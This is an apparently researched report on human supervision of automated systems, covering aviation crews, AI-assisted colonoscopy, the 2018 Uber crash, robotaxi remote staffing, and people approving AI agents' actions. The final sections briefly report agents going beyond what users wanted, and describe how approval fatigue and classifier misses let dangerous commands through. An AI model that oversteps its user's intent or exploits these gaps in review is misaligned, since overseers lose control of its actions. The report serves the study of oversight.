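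Similarly, in the 2014 study, seven of the 16 pilots said their airline's refresher training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, and they handled the three faults no better than the others. With groups this small, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

Training can work better when it is less predictable. In 2018 Landman and colleagues had 20 pilots practise handling control failures in an unfamiliar aircraft, half in a varied, unpredictable order and half in a fixed order. The pilots given the unpredictable order took longer to identify failures during training, but did better in a surprise test that required them to apply their training to a new situation. The study did not show whether the advantage lasts until the next annual check.

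Employers may find it hard to adopt unpredictable practice. It makes trainees look worse while they are learning, so a company that judges a course by its pass rate will prefer predictable practice, which is less useful. Examiners also want every candidate to face the same test, for fairness, but candidates soon learn what to expect from a standard test. One solution is to keep the graded check standard and use the rest of the simulator time for surprises.

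### Doctors who work with AI

Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on a similar concern about AI in colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four centres in Poland introduced an AI tool that marks suspected growths on the screen. Afterwards, the doctors used it for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date.

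The researchers compared unaided examinations in the three months before the tool arrived with those in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After adjustment for patients' age, sex and other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

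The drop may have occurred because the doctors had come to rely on the tool and searched less carefully without it. However, the study did not randomly assign doctors or centres to adopt AI, and it had no comparison centres without AI. Anything else that changed at the same time, such as the patients, could also have caused the drop.

Two of the study's figures are a reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the 734 examinations *with* AI, which is also below the original 28.4%. Randomized trials have generally found that these tools raise detection, so either the doctors' skill fell by more than the tool could make up for, or something else lowered the rate in both groups. Workload is one possible cause, because the study counted 795 examinations before the tool arrived and 1,382 in the same length of time afterwards, an increase of 74%. If the doctors were that much busier,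 haste or fatigue could explain part of the result.

The study therefore suggests that people who oversee AI may lose skill within months, but it doesn't prove it. A trial that randomly assigned some centres to adopt the tool later would give much stronger evidence. Meanwhile, a hospital could schedule regular sessions without AI, both to give doctors practice and to check whether their unaided detection was falling.

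### Do two pilots still need to be awake?

Airliners of the 1950s could carry a captain, a copilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Automation has replaced the last three. European rules now require two pilots for commercial flights in any jet and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. On long flights, airlines add a third or fourth pilot so that two can stay at the controls while others rest.

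Airbus and Dassault asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in 2017 to consider smaller crews, according to Forbes' *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. Their main proposal, extended minimum-crew operations, would let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. The manufacturers argued that this would ease a pilot shortage and improve rest on long flights, and the lone pilots would have to meet higher standards of health and experience (AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase*).

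Supporters also point out that little happens during cruise and that pilots already spend parts of it alone. Under European guidance, one pilot may nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes and then has 20 minutes to wake up fully. The proposal would extend the time alone to between two and two and a half hours.

EASA commissioned research to find out whether this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The researchers reviewed earlier studies, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. They published their conclusions in June 2025, in Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*. Their main concerns were these:

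- **Incapacitation.** In an older experiment, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague had become subtly incapacitated. The researchers found no device that could match a human colleague across the full range of symptoms.
- **Fatigue.** In one of the simulator experiments, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period. Several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.
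- **Waking up.** People can think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after waking. A lone pilot with an emergency might have to handle it for that long with little reliable help.
- **Cross-checking.** One lone pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot came back.
- **Physical needs.** Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet breaks on average, about as long as the planned solo period.

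Some results were more favourable. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just been resting. But the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began, so the test did not cover the hardest part, which is waking up and returning to the cockpit during an emergency.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is a weaker claim than that solo cruising is dangerous. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of several planned systems, including those for monitoring the pilot, so the researchers could not judge how well they would work. Still, a company that wants to remove a safeguard should have to show that its replacement works, as the NRC requires of plants that want a smaller crew.

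The expected savings were also doubtful. Longer duty periods might make the change profitable, but the researchers assumed regulators would keep the present limits on flying hours. Airlines would also have to pay for new equipment, procedures and training.

EASA accepted the conclusion for current cockpits. It left open the possibility of a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors the pilot's alertness, if manufacturers first prove the technology on normal two-pilot flights. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) had reported in January that the agency was postponing its decision from 2027 to 2030.

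Pilots' unions welcomed the result. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, told the International Civil Aviation Organization that automation can make two pilots safer but cannot replace one of them. The American union ALPA had already called the plan "a gamble with safety" in 2024. Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* reproduces a statement in which pilots' representatives accepted that the study did not settle the question but said that commercial convenience must not come before safety.

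The unions have jobs to protect and the manufacturers have aircraft to sell, so the incidents are better evidence than either side's statements. In February 2024 the copilot of a Lufthansa Airbus A321 lost consciousness while the captain was in the toilet, and the aircraft flew for about ten minutes with nobody in control. The autopilot kept it steady and nobody was hurt, which partly supports the manufacturers' case. But the copilot could not raise the alarm, and the captain could not get in until the copilot recovered enough to open the door. EASA has warned in a bulletin that other periods with one pilot in the cockpit have led to long stretches of unmonitored flight.

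Lapses of alertness are more common than medical emergencies. *ECA sieht kaum Fortschritte beim Ermüdungsmanagement der Airlines* reports a survey by the European Cockpit Association, a pilots' group, in which three in four European pilots said they had briefly fallen asleep in the cockpit. Tired pilots may have been more likely to answer, but even if the true share is much lower, an airline can't assume that the pilot left at the controls will stay awake.

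Machines could take over the jobs of the navigator and the flight engineer because those jobs consisted largely of defined technical tasks. The second pilot also watches the first, questions decisions and notices when something is wrong with a colleague, so the manufacturers' comparison with those older jobs leaves out much of the second pilot's work. Better autopilots do none of these things, and may make them more necessary by making the cruise less eventful.

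The Air France 447 accident is a problem for both sides. Two pilots were awake in the cockpit and still lost control, so a second pilot does not guarantee safety, especially when both have the same gap in their training. But the accident shows how little a pilot returning from rest may be able to do, and the manufacturers' plan depends on that pilot in almost every serious emergency.

On September 29, 2026, the US FAA ended the exemptions that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citations, which are much smaller than airliners but certified for two pilots (Htin, 2026, *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft*). According to Comoglio (2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*), the exemption was 40 years old and the change affects about 1,250 aircraft.

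In September 2026 EASA was working towards specific requirements for AI in aviation, as developers demonstrated cockpit systems in Cologne (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). EASA's plan to test such systems with both pilots present is sensible, because a pilot can catch the system's mistakes while the agency learns how often it makes them. But flights with two pilots can't show whether a lone pilot will stay alert for two and a half hours. Before changing the minimum crew, the agency would also need long solo trials in simulators, at night, with faults the pilots don't expect.

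## People who supervise self-driving cars and drones

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the car made a mistake, but she was looking down at her phone.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software classified her first as a vehicle, then also as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. It determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid her. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when braking could only make a crash less severe, and relied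 on the overseer to act instead. The overseer looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The car was a Volvo with built-in emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its own system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that the standard braking would have avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The standard system would also have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before the impact, which might have made the overseer look up.

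### From two people in the test car to one

When the overseer began training in 2017, Uber put two people in each test car: one behind the wheel, ready to take over, and one in the passenger seat, who labelled unusual events for the engineers on a laptop. In September and October 2017, about five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel. It had installed a tablet that made labelling easier, and using one person per car let it run more cars.

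Uber's reasoning covered only the second person's official task, but the NTSB pointed out that a passenger could also spot a hazard and remind the driver of their responsibilities. Aircraft manufacturers leave out much the same work when they compare the second pilot to the navigator. Removing the second person also gave the remaining overseer a reason to look away from the road, because she now had to use the tablet.

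The work was repetitive and could be long. Uber allowed up to 10 hours of driving and required a break of 20 to 40 minutes after four and a half hours. The test route in Tempe was an 11.2-mile loop, which this overseer had completed 73 times with the car driving itself. Uber expected her to keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake.

A stricter hours limit would probably not have saved Herzberg. The NTSB ruled out fatigue, although the overseer had finished her previous shift in the early hours of that morning, had a chance to sleep for seven hours, and travelled to Tucson and back before work. She had been driving for only about 45 minutes. The vigilance decrement doesn't explain the crash well either, because records show that her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, so her attention was divided from the start.

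The NTSB blamed automation complacency, which is plausible after 73 loops. But her behaviour would also fit breaking the phone rule because she didn't expect anyone to notice. Either way, the remedy includes checking on the overseer.

Uber could monitor its overseers because every self-driving car had a camera pointed at the driver's seat. Supervisors rarely watched the footage, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they still caught 18 overseers breaking the phone rule. Uber fired nine and retrained the other nine. With so few checks, the true number may have been much higher.

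Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this overseer's footage before the crash. Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. During the fatal trip she spent nearly a third of the time looking down, including 26.5 seconds straight on an earlier pass along the same stretch of road. Anyone reviewing a similar recording would have noticed the problem within minutes.

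### What the NTSB found and who was prosecuted

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the overseer's failure to monitor the road and the car because she was distracted by her phone. It estimated that an attentive person would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risk poorly, supervising its overseers weakly and doing too little to prevent complacency. Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing also contributed. When Uber began testing there, the state required only that someone, inside or outside an automated car, direct its movement if necessary. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test.

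The NTSB does not assign legal liability, so prosecutors had to decide whether to bring charges. In March 2019 an Arizona county attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the overseer, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. She was the only person prosecuted, although investigators had also traced the accident to her managers' decisions.

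Uber resumed testing in December 2018 under much stricter rules of its own. It put two people in each car again and left labelling to the passenger. It limited time in the driver's seat to 4 hours per shift, with a compulsory break after 2, and introduced annual recertification. A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking on.

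These changes cover all four kinds of rule that regulators use in the older industries, but Uber adopted them voluntarily and only after a death. It is hard to say how well they worked because, by the time of the NTSB's report, Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, where a serious crash was unlikely anyway.

### Driving remotely, giving advice and watching a fleet

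Many driverless cars now carry passengers with no supervisor on board. The people who support these cars work from offices, and the number of cars each person can safely cover depends on what their job involves.

Remote driving means steering and braking a vehicle over a data connection. It takes continuous attention, so one person can drive only one vehicle at a time. Hawkins (2026), in *Robotaxi companies won't say how often remote operators intervene*, reports that Tesla is the only company that says it lets remote staff control its cars.

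An adviser responds to requests for help from a car that is still driving itself. Waymo uses this method for its driverless taxis in several American cities. Its agents "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle", according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Only a team in the United States that handles crashes and other incidents could move a stopped car. An adviser can cover many cars because most don't need help at any given moment.

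Researchers who study robots use a simple formula for the maximum:

*N* = 1 + *T* ÷ *t*

where *N* is the number of vehicles, *T* is how long each can run without help and *t* is how long it takes to help one. If a car runs for 30 minutes between requests and each request takes a minute, one person could in theory cover 31 cars. That assumes the requests never overlap and the adviser understands each scene immediately.

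Watching a fleet is different because the overseer has to notice trouble that the vehicles haven't reported. Someone who watches ten cars and looks at each for two seconds returns to the same car every 20 seconds. The Tempe car hit Herzberg 5.6 seconds after detecting her, so a remote observer could easily miss an entire emergency like that. The cars must therefore be able to handle sudden hazards themselves, and the observer is useful mainly for problems that develop slowly.

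Safe staffing levels also depend on what happens if nobody answers a vehicle's request for help. A car that can pull over and wait needs less supervision, much as a reactor that can handle accidents without human help needs fewer operators. But stopping can be dangerous if the car blocks a fire engine or sits on a railway crossing.

An adviser with enough time can still give the wrong answer. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported at least 19 cases in which Waymo cars broke the law around school buses. In one case, according to School Bus Fleet, the NTSB found that a car had sent a remote agent the question, "Is this a school bus with active signals?" Companies say that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Senator Markey's office, which investigated seven American companies in 2026, argues that an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car casts doubt on that claim. A car that requests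 help because it can't interpret the scene may have no good way to detect a wrong answer. Limiting the number of cars per person prevents rushed answers, but advisers also need training and a clear view of the scene.

### How many cars each person covers

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the clearest recent figures. As of February 17, 2026, the company had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, which works out to about 43 cars per agent. Filling 70 posts around the clock would take about 370 people, assuming the same 5.3 people per post as at a nuclear plant.

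The figure of 43 exaggerates how many moving cars each agent covers, because many of the 3,000 are parked, charging or under repair at any given time. Waymo also reported that its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. If they average 20 mph, the calculation is:

4,000,000 miles ÷ 20 mph = 200,000 hours of driving a week

70 agents × 168 hours = 11,760 agent-hours a week

200,000 ÷ 11,760 ≈ 17 moving cars per agent

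The result depends on the assumed speed, and would be about 23 cars per agent at 15 mph and 14 at 25 mph. It is also an average over the week, so an agent may cover more cars on a busy evening. Even so, the agents can't be watching whole journeys. Waymo provides more than 400,000 rides a week, so even if its agents were never idle, they could spend no more than about 1.8 minutes on each ride.

In late 2023 Cruise, a driverless taxi company that General Motors has since closed, reported a similar ratio of about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. It said its cars received help 2% to 4% of the time. These figures imply that an assistant was busy for 30% (15 × 2%) to 80% (20 × 4%) of a shift. An assistant would have plenty of spare time to handle a sudden rush of requests at 30%, but little at 80%.

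A staffing ratio based on average demand can leave too few agents when many cars need help at once. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could cross junctions where the lights were out, but they sometimes requested confirmation from an agent that it was safe. The company later acknowledged that a surge in requests had left some cars waiting for answers, which added to the congestion. If 300 cars requested help in the same minute and each answer took a minute, 70 agents would need more than four minutes to respond to them all.

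Outsiders can't tell how close other companies are to this problem without knowing how often their cars request help. Senator Markey's office asked the seven companies about this in February 2026, and also about staff qualifications, locations and communication delays. According to the title of Hawkins's article, the companies would not say.

### Experiments on supervising several vehicles

Most experiments on supervising several vehicles at once have used simulated drones, missiles or robots rather than cars. In 2007 Cummings and Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight. The missiles flew themselves, and participants redirected them to urgent targets while handling other tasks. With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance and understood the situation less well. The researchers compared this result with studies of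 air traffic controllers, whose performance fell when they handled 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11.

Cummings and Guerlain also found that performance declined markedly once people were busy more than about 70% of the time. EUROCONTROL's limit for air traffic controllers, 42 minutes of work per hour, is also 70%. Because these figures agree, the share of time spent busy is a more promising basis for a workload limit than the number of vehicles, which means little unless we know how much attention each vehicle needs. Cruise's assistants would have been comfortably under a 70% limit at the lower end of the company's figures and over it at the upper end.

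The number of vehicles can also affect how well people search. In 2010 Chen, Barnes and Qu had participants use four or eight simulated ground robots to look for targets. With eight robots, participants found fewer targets and were less aware of what was going on, although the robots gave them more views of the area.

In 2008 Cummings and Mitchell examined why the simple formula overestimates how many vehicles one person can manage. The formula leaves out the time a vehicle spends waiting while the overseer deals with another one, works out what the waiting vehicle needs, or fails to notice that it needs anything. When they added these delays to a model of drone supervision, the predicted number of vehicles per person fell by up to 67%. A 67% drop would reduce the 31 cars in the earlier example to about 10.

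The largest delays came from overseers losing track of the situation. Even when highly automated drones needed a person only for exceptions, delays reduced the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by 36%. A company that counts only the minutes its staff spend answering requests will therefore tend to assign them too many vehicles.

Supervisors can also have too few tasks, which leaves them prone to distraction. In 2013 Cummings and colleagues asked participants to supervise several simulated vehicles for four hours, with something to do only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted for almost half of the time. But four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of it, and one of them did well by checking back regularly. People may therefore be able to supervise well despite some distraction if they return to the screens often enough.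 The Tempe overseer couldn't rely on occasional checks, because a car travelling at 45 mph can need help within seconds.

A taxi company can't use any of these experiments to decide how many cars to assign to each person, because the participants worked for hours rather than months and knew that researchers were watching them. Companies could get better evidence from their own operations by randomly varying the number of cars per person, within safe limits, and mixing in test requests with known answers. The delays and error rates would show how many cars a person can supervise before performance begins to fall.

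### Rules that set numbers or hours

China and Germany have both set limits for remote staff, but for different jobs. The table compares these limits with the rules Uber adopted after the crash.

| | Vehicles per person | Hours | Training and tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, driverless taxis (2023) | At most 3 per remote safety officer | No separate limit | Training before starting work and after changes to the automated driving functions |
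| Germany, remote driving (2025) | 1 at a time | Existing rules on driving and rest times | Training before starting work, then regular skill checks |
| Uber, test cars (2018) | 2 people in each car | 4 hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after 2 | At least 30 hours of instruction, then annual recertification |

The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) allow a company to replace the safety officer in a taxi with a remote one only if the car is fully autonomous, the city government approves, and the company has at least one remote officer for every three cars. Buses must still have a driver or safety officer on board. Remote officers must be able to take control in a critical situation, which helps explain why the ratio is much stricter than Waymo's.

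If Waymo has 17 moving cars per agent, China's ratio of three cars per person would require nearly six times as many staff. The guidelines don't explain why the ministry chose three. Human Progress, an American website that supports new technology, attributes the ratio partly to fear of job losses among taxi drivers and says China has since loosened it. If jobs were part of the reason, the ratio is weaker evidence of how many cars a person can safely supervise. The guidelines were a trial version, and local authorities could set stricter requirements.

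Germany's rules for remote driving, Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), are closer to those of the older industries. They took effect on December 1, 2025, and expire at the end of November 2030. A remote driver may drive only one vehicle at a time and must follow the existing rules on driving and rest times. The vehicle's owner must make sure the driver follows both requirements.

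The ordinance adds no new limit on driving hours, so any limit depends on the vehicle. For heavy trucks, EU law generally allows 9 hours of driving a day and requires a 45-minute break after 4.5 hours. Those rules don't cover ordinary passenger cars, although driving one through a screen may be just as tiring.

Owners must have enough qualified remote drivers for the vehicles they operate. The ordinance gives no number, but the authorities must revoke the operating permit if there are no longer enough. They can also attach conditions to a permit, including extra staff in the control station, according to the law firm CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*. Owners must check drivers' skills regularly by accompanying them, reviewing recordings or testing them in a simulator. Drivers who aren't reliable enough may not work. The ordinance doesn't say how often the checks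 must happen, so a company could leave longer gaps between them than an airline may.

Germany also regulates the delay between what happens on the road and what the remote driver can do about it. The time for the picture to reach the driver, plus the time for a command to reach the vehicle, should total no more than 0.2 seconds. If the delay is longer, the driver must slow down to

*v*′ = *v* × 0.2 ÷ *L*

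where *v* is the original speed and *L* is the total delay in seconds. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels 2.8 metres in 0.2 seconds. If the delay rises to 0.25 seconds, the driver must slow to 40 km/h, which keeps the distance the same. This is a good example of a performance-based rule that an inspector can easily check. In the United States, by contrast, Senator Markey's office found that companies were deciding for themselves how much delay was safe.

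The German limit of one vehicle applies only to people who are driving remotely. Separate legislation covers vehicles that drive themselves, and the ordinance leaves it unchanged. The ordinance could still produce useful evidence, because it requires owners to commission independent research, with yearly reports, into how remote driving affects traffic safety and the drivers.

California revised its rules for driverless vehicles on April 28, 2026, in what the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes as a comprehensive update. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. This is another performance-based rule, and it limits how long a firefighter with a car in the way must wait for an answer. However, a prompt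 answer doesn't guarantee that the person answering is rested or can get the car to move. Regulators would also need to check response times during a power cut or an earthquake, because an average over a normal month would hide the worst delays. Driverless taxi companies must also meet the state Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements, which the new rules did not change, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

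In the United States, the FAA's Part 107, which covers most commercial drones, limits workload by barring one person from flying more than one aircraft at a time without a waiver. The pilot or a team of observers must also keep the drone in sight, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. In August 2025 the FAA proposed new rules, Part 108, to make longer flights routine. Operators would have to develop their own training programs and ensure that staff were qualified and fit for duty, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025).

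An executive order had set a deadline of April 2, 2026, for the final rule. The FAA missed it and sent the rule to the White House for review on July 10. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) reported five days later that the text was still not public. The final wording on hours will matter because a general duty to keep staff fit lets each company decide how much fatigue is acceptable, unless fixed limits back it up as they do at nuclear plants.

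Senator Markey plans to introduce a bill on remote assistance for driverless cars. His office says the bill will set standards for where staff work, what qualifications they need and how long communications may take, and will require companies to report more about their operations. That list does not include working hours or the number of cars per person. The reporting requirement could be the most useful part if it makes companies disclose how often their cars send requests for help, how long staff take to answer and how often those answers are wrong. Regulators need those figures to set a sensible ratio of cars to staff.

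## People who approve the actions of AI agents

Many people who oversee AI agents work like remote advisers for driverless cars, who act only when a car sends a request. The agent proposes an action, such as deleting a file or publishing code, and waits for a person to approve or reject it. One agent can send hundreds of these requests in a day, and the person answering them often has other work to finish.

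### How an approval request works

An agent combines an AI model with ordinary software. The model plans a step, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model plans the next step. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, explains that the software can also include checkpoints, where the agent must wait for a person's approval.

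In its manual mode, Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks the user for approval before it runs a command or changes a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The user can approve the action, reject it or tell the agent to stop asking about commands of that kind.

Some systems refer only the riskier actions to a person. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) examines one in which a program gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold go ahead automatically, and the rest go to a reviewer. Lowering the threshold sends the reviewer more of the dangerous actions but also more of the harmless ones, so whoever sets it also decides how much work the reviewer has.

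Companies have a reason to set a low threshold for referring actions to a reviewer. Turan assigned a penalty of 50 to letting through an action that the system should have blocked, 5 to letting through one that needed approval, and 1 to referring a harmless action. The policy with the lowest total penalty was to refer almost everything. But the calculation assumes that the reviewer always gives the right answer, however many requests they have already handled.

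A reviewer with approval fatigue may approve the 300th request of the day without reading it, so referring more actions to reviewers can make the system less safe.

### What 500 requests a day require

Turan compares a system that refers five actions a day with one that refers 500. Suppose that a proper check takes three minutes, and that a reviewer can spend 4.8 hours of an eight-hour day on checks, with the rest going to breaks and other work. Then:

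500 requests × 3 minutes = 1,500 minutes = 25 hours

25 hours ÷ 4.8 hours per reviewer ≈ 5.2 reviewers

A company whose agents make 500 requests a day, each taking three minutes to review, needs about five reviewers. Five would get through 480 requests and leave 20 waiting at the end of the day. If only five requests a day needed review, one person could handle them in 15 minutes. If the agents also run at night and at weekends, the company needs relief staff as well, as a nuclear plant does.

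If a company assigns one reviewer to all 500 requests, that person has about 35 seconds for each. The reviewer can keep up only by reading less, and nobody watching the queue would notice a problem because the requests would still get answers.

The number of requests can affect a reviewer's workload more than their difficulty does. Five hard requests at 20 minutes each take 100 minutes, while 500 easy ones at 30 seconds each take 250 minutes. A manager who looks only at difficulty would underestimate the second job, which also gives the reviewer more reason to stop reading the requests.

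Computer security teams already face this problem on a larger scale. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a 2023 survey by the security company Vectra AI, in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of them. Reviewing all 4,484 at three minutes each would take 224 hours a day, or the working time of about 47 reviewers.

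Conklin and colleagues also argue that a reviewer's capacity changes with the situation. Their example is a submarine technician who monitors cyber alerts alongside other duties and is busiest when many other vessels are nearby. They propose estimating the technician's load from data the submarine already records, such as its depth and recent manoeuvres, and holding back low-value alerts at busy times. They have not tested this on people. Their point about capacity is still reasonable, and it means that even with a daily limit, reviewers may get too many requests in their busiest hour.

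### A simulation of a tiring reviewer

To estimate how fatigue changes the best policy, Turan simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable with each request:

*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

where *r* is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action, *ℓ* is the number of requests reviewed so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches everything for the first 25 requests. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each request, to 60% at the 45th and 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

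Turan applied this formula to 125 actions that a programming agent might propose, many of them deliberately hard cases, such as disguised destructive commands. By Turan's own judgement, 42 were safe, 52 needed approval and 31 should never run. A mix of fixed rules and a language model scored their risk. Turan then varied the threshold to find what share of actions to refer so that the fewest dangerous ones got through.

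| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions referred at the best setting | Dangerous actions that get through at that setting | Dangerous actions that get through when all are referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the share of dangerous actions that got through was 42% when the reviewer saw 64% of all actions and 57% when the reviewer saw all of them. These figures are high partly because the cases were hard for the scoring program and because the reviewer was overloaded, with 80 requests even at the best setting.

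Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and much of the result follows from that assumption. If dangerous actions were spread evenly through the 125 requests and the reviewer saw every request, the formula alone would let about 52% of the dangerous actions through. Real reviewers might tire faster or more slowly, and they make mistakes even when fresh. The simulation therefore shows that more referrals *can* make a system less safe, but a company cannot use it to work out how many requests are too many.

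Turan also tested whether reviewers would agree on which actions are risky, but the three raters were language models with different personas. They agreed moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The "pragmatic" rater called 87 actions safe and the "cautious" one only 45. People might agree more or less than that. If they disagree as much, a company will need to tell its overseers how much risk to accept, because otherwise decisions will depend on who is on shift.

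The argument for fewer referrals assumes a fixed number of reviewers. Under the same formula, if the system referred all 125 actions and five reviewers took 25 each, they would never tire and would catch every dangerous action. The simulation therefore supports both sending fewer requests and hiring more reviewers as ways for a company to respond to approval fatigue.

### What developers approve in practice

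Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post reported 93%. Neither rate is proof that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they read plans more carefully. This is plausible, since a plan covers a whole piece of work and arrives less often. But people can also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the two rejection rates do not measure the same thing.

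Many users also avoid some or all of the requests. About half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version have written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, citing an Anthropic study, reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users give the agent more freedom. The difference could be due to automation complacency, or experienced users may have learned which tasks are safe to hand over.

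An Anthropic experiment tested more directly how well people check permission requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a program that decides whether to block an action, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

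The testers added little to what the classifier caught. They caught only 6 commands that the classifier allowed, while the classifier caught 800 that they approved. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits approval fatigue, although testers who reached 50 requests may have been those who clicked through fastest from the start. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because more than four in five dangerous commands got through even early in a session. Some testers may have treated the requests as a formality or not understood the commands.

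Anthropic used these results to justify replacing manual approval with the classifier as the default for new sessions on several of its plans from August 14, 2026, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment where a mistake would not damage their own projects. Their results are a poor guide to what a trained overseer could do if the whole job were reviewing a limited number of requests each day. The experiment still shows that a company should not count an ordinary user clicking through prompts as a strong safeguard.

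The classifier makes mistakes too. According to Anthropic, in an earlier test it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Claude Code also returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress. The user, who has had little recent practice at judging the agent's actions, then has to judge an agent that has repeatedly attempted risky ones.

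### Reviewing work that looks finished

Overseers also have to judge an agent's finished work, often with no warning that anything is wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) began with interviews of 12 regular users of AI. Most said that how closely they checked depended on the stakes and the time available. One described checking at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Several did not notice that they had stopped checking until something went visibly wrong, such as an AI system citing an article that did not exist.

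The researchers then asked 36 people to each complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, code that passed the automatic checks despite a hidden defect in two others, and code that visibly failed the checks in the remaining two. The instructions warned participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

Participants found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company therefore gains little by asking overseers to confirm that they are confident in what they approve.

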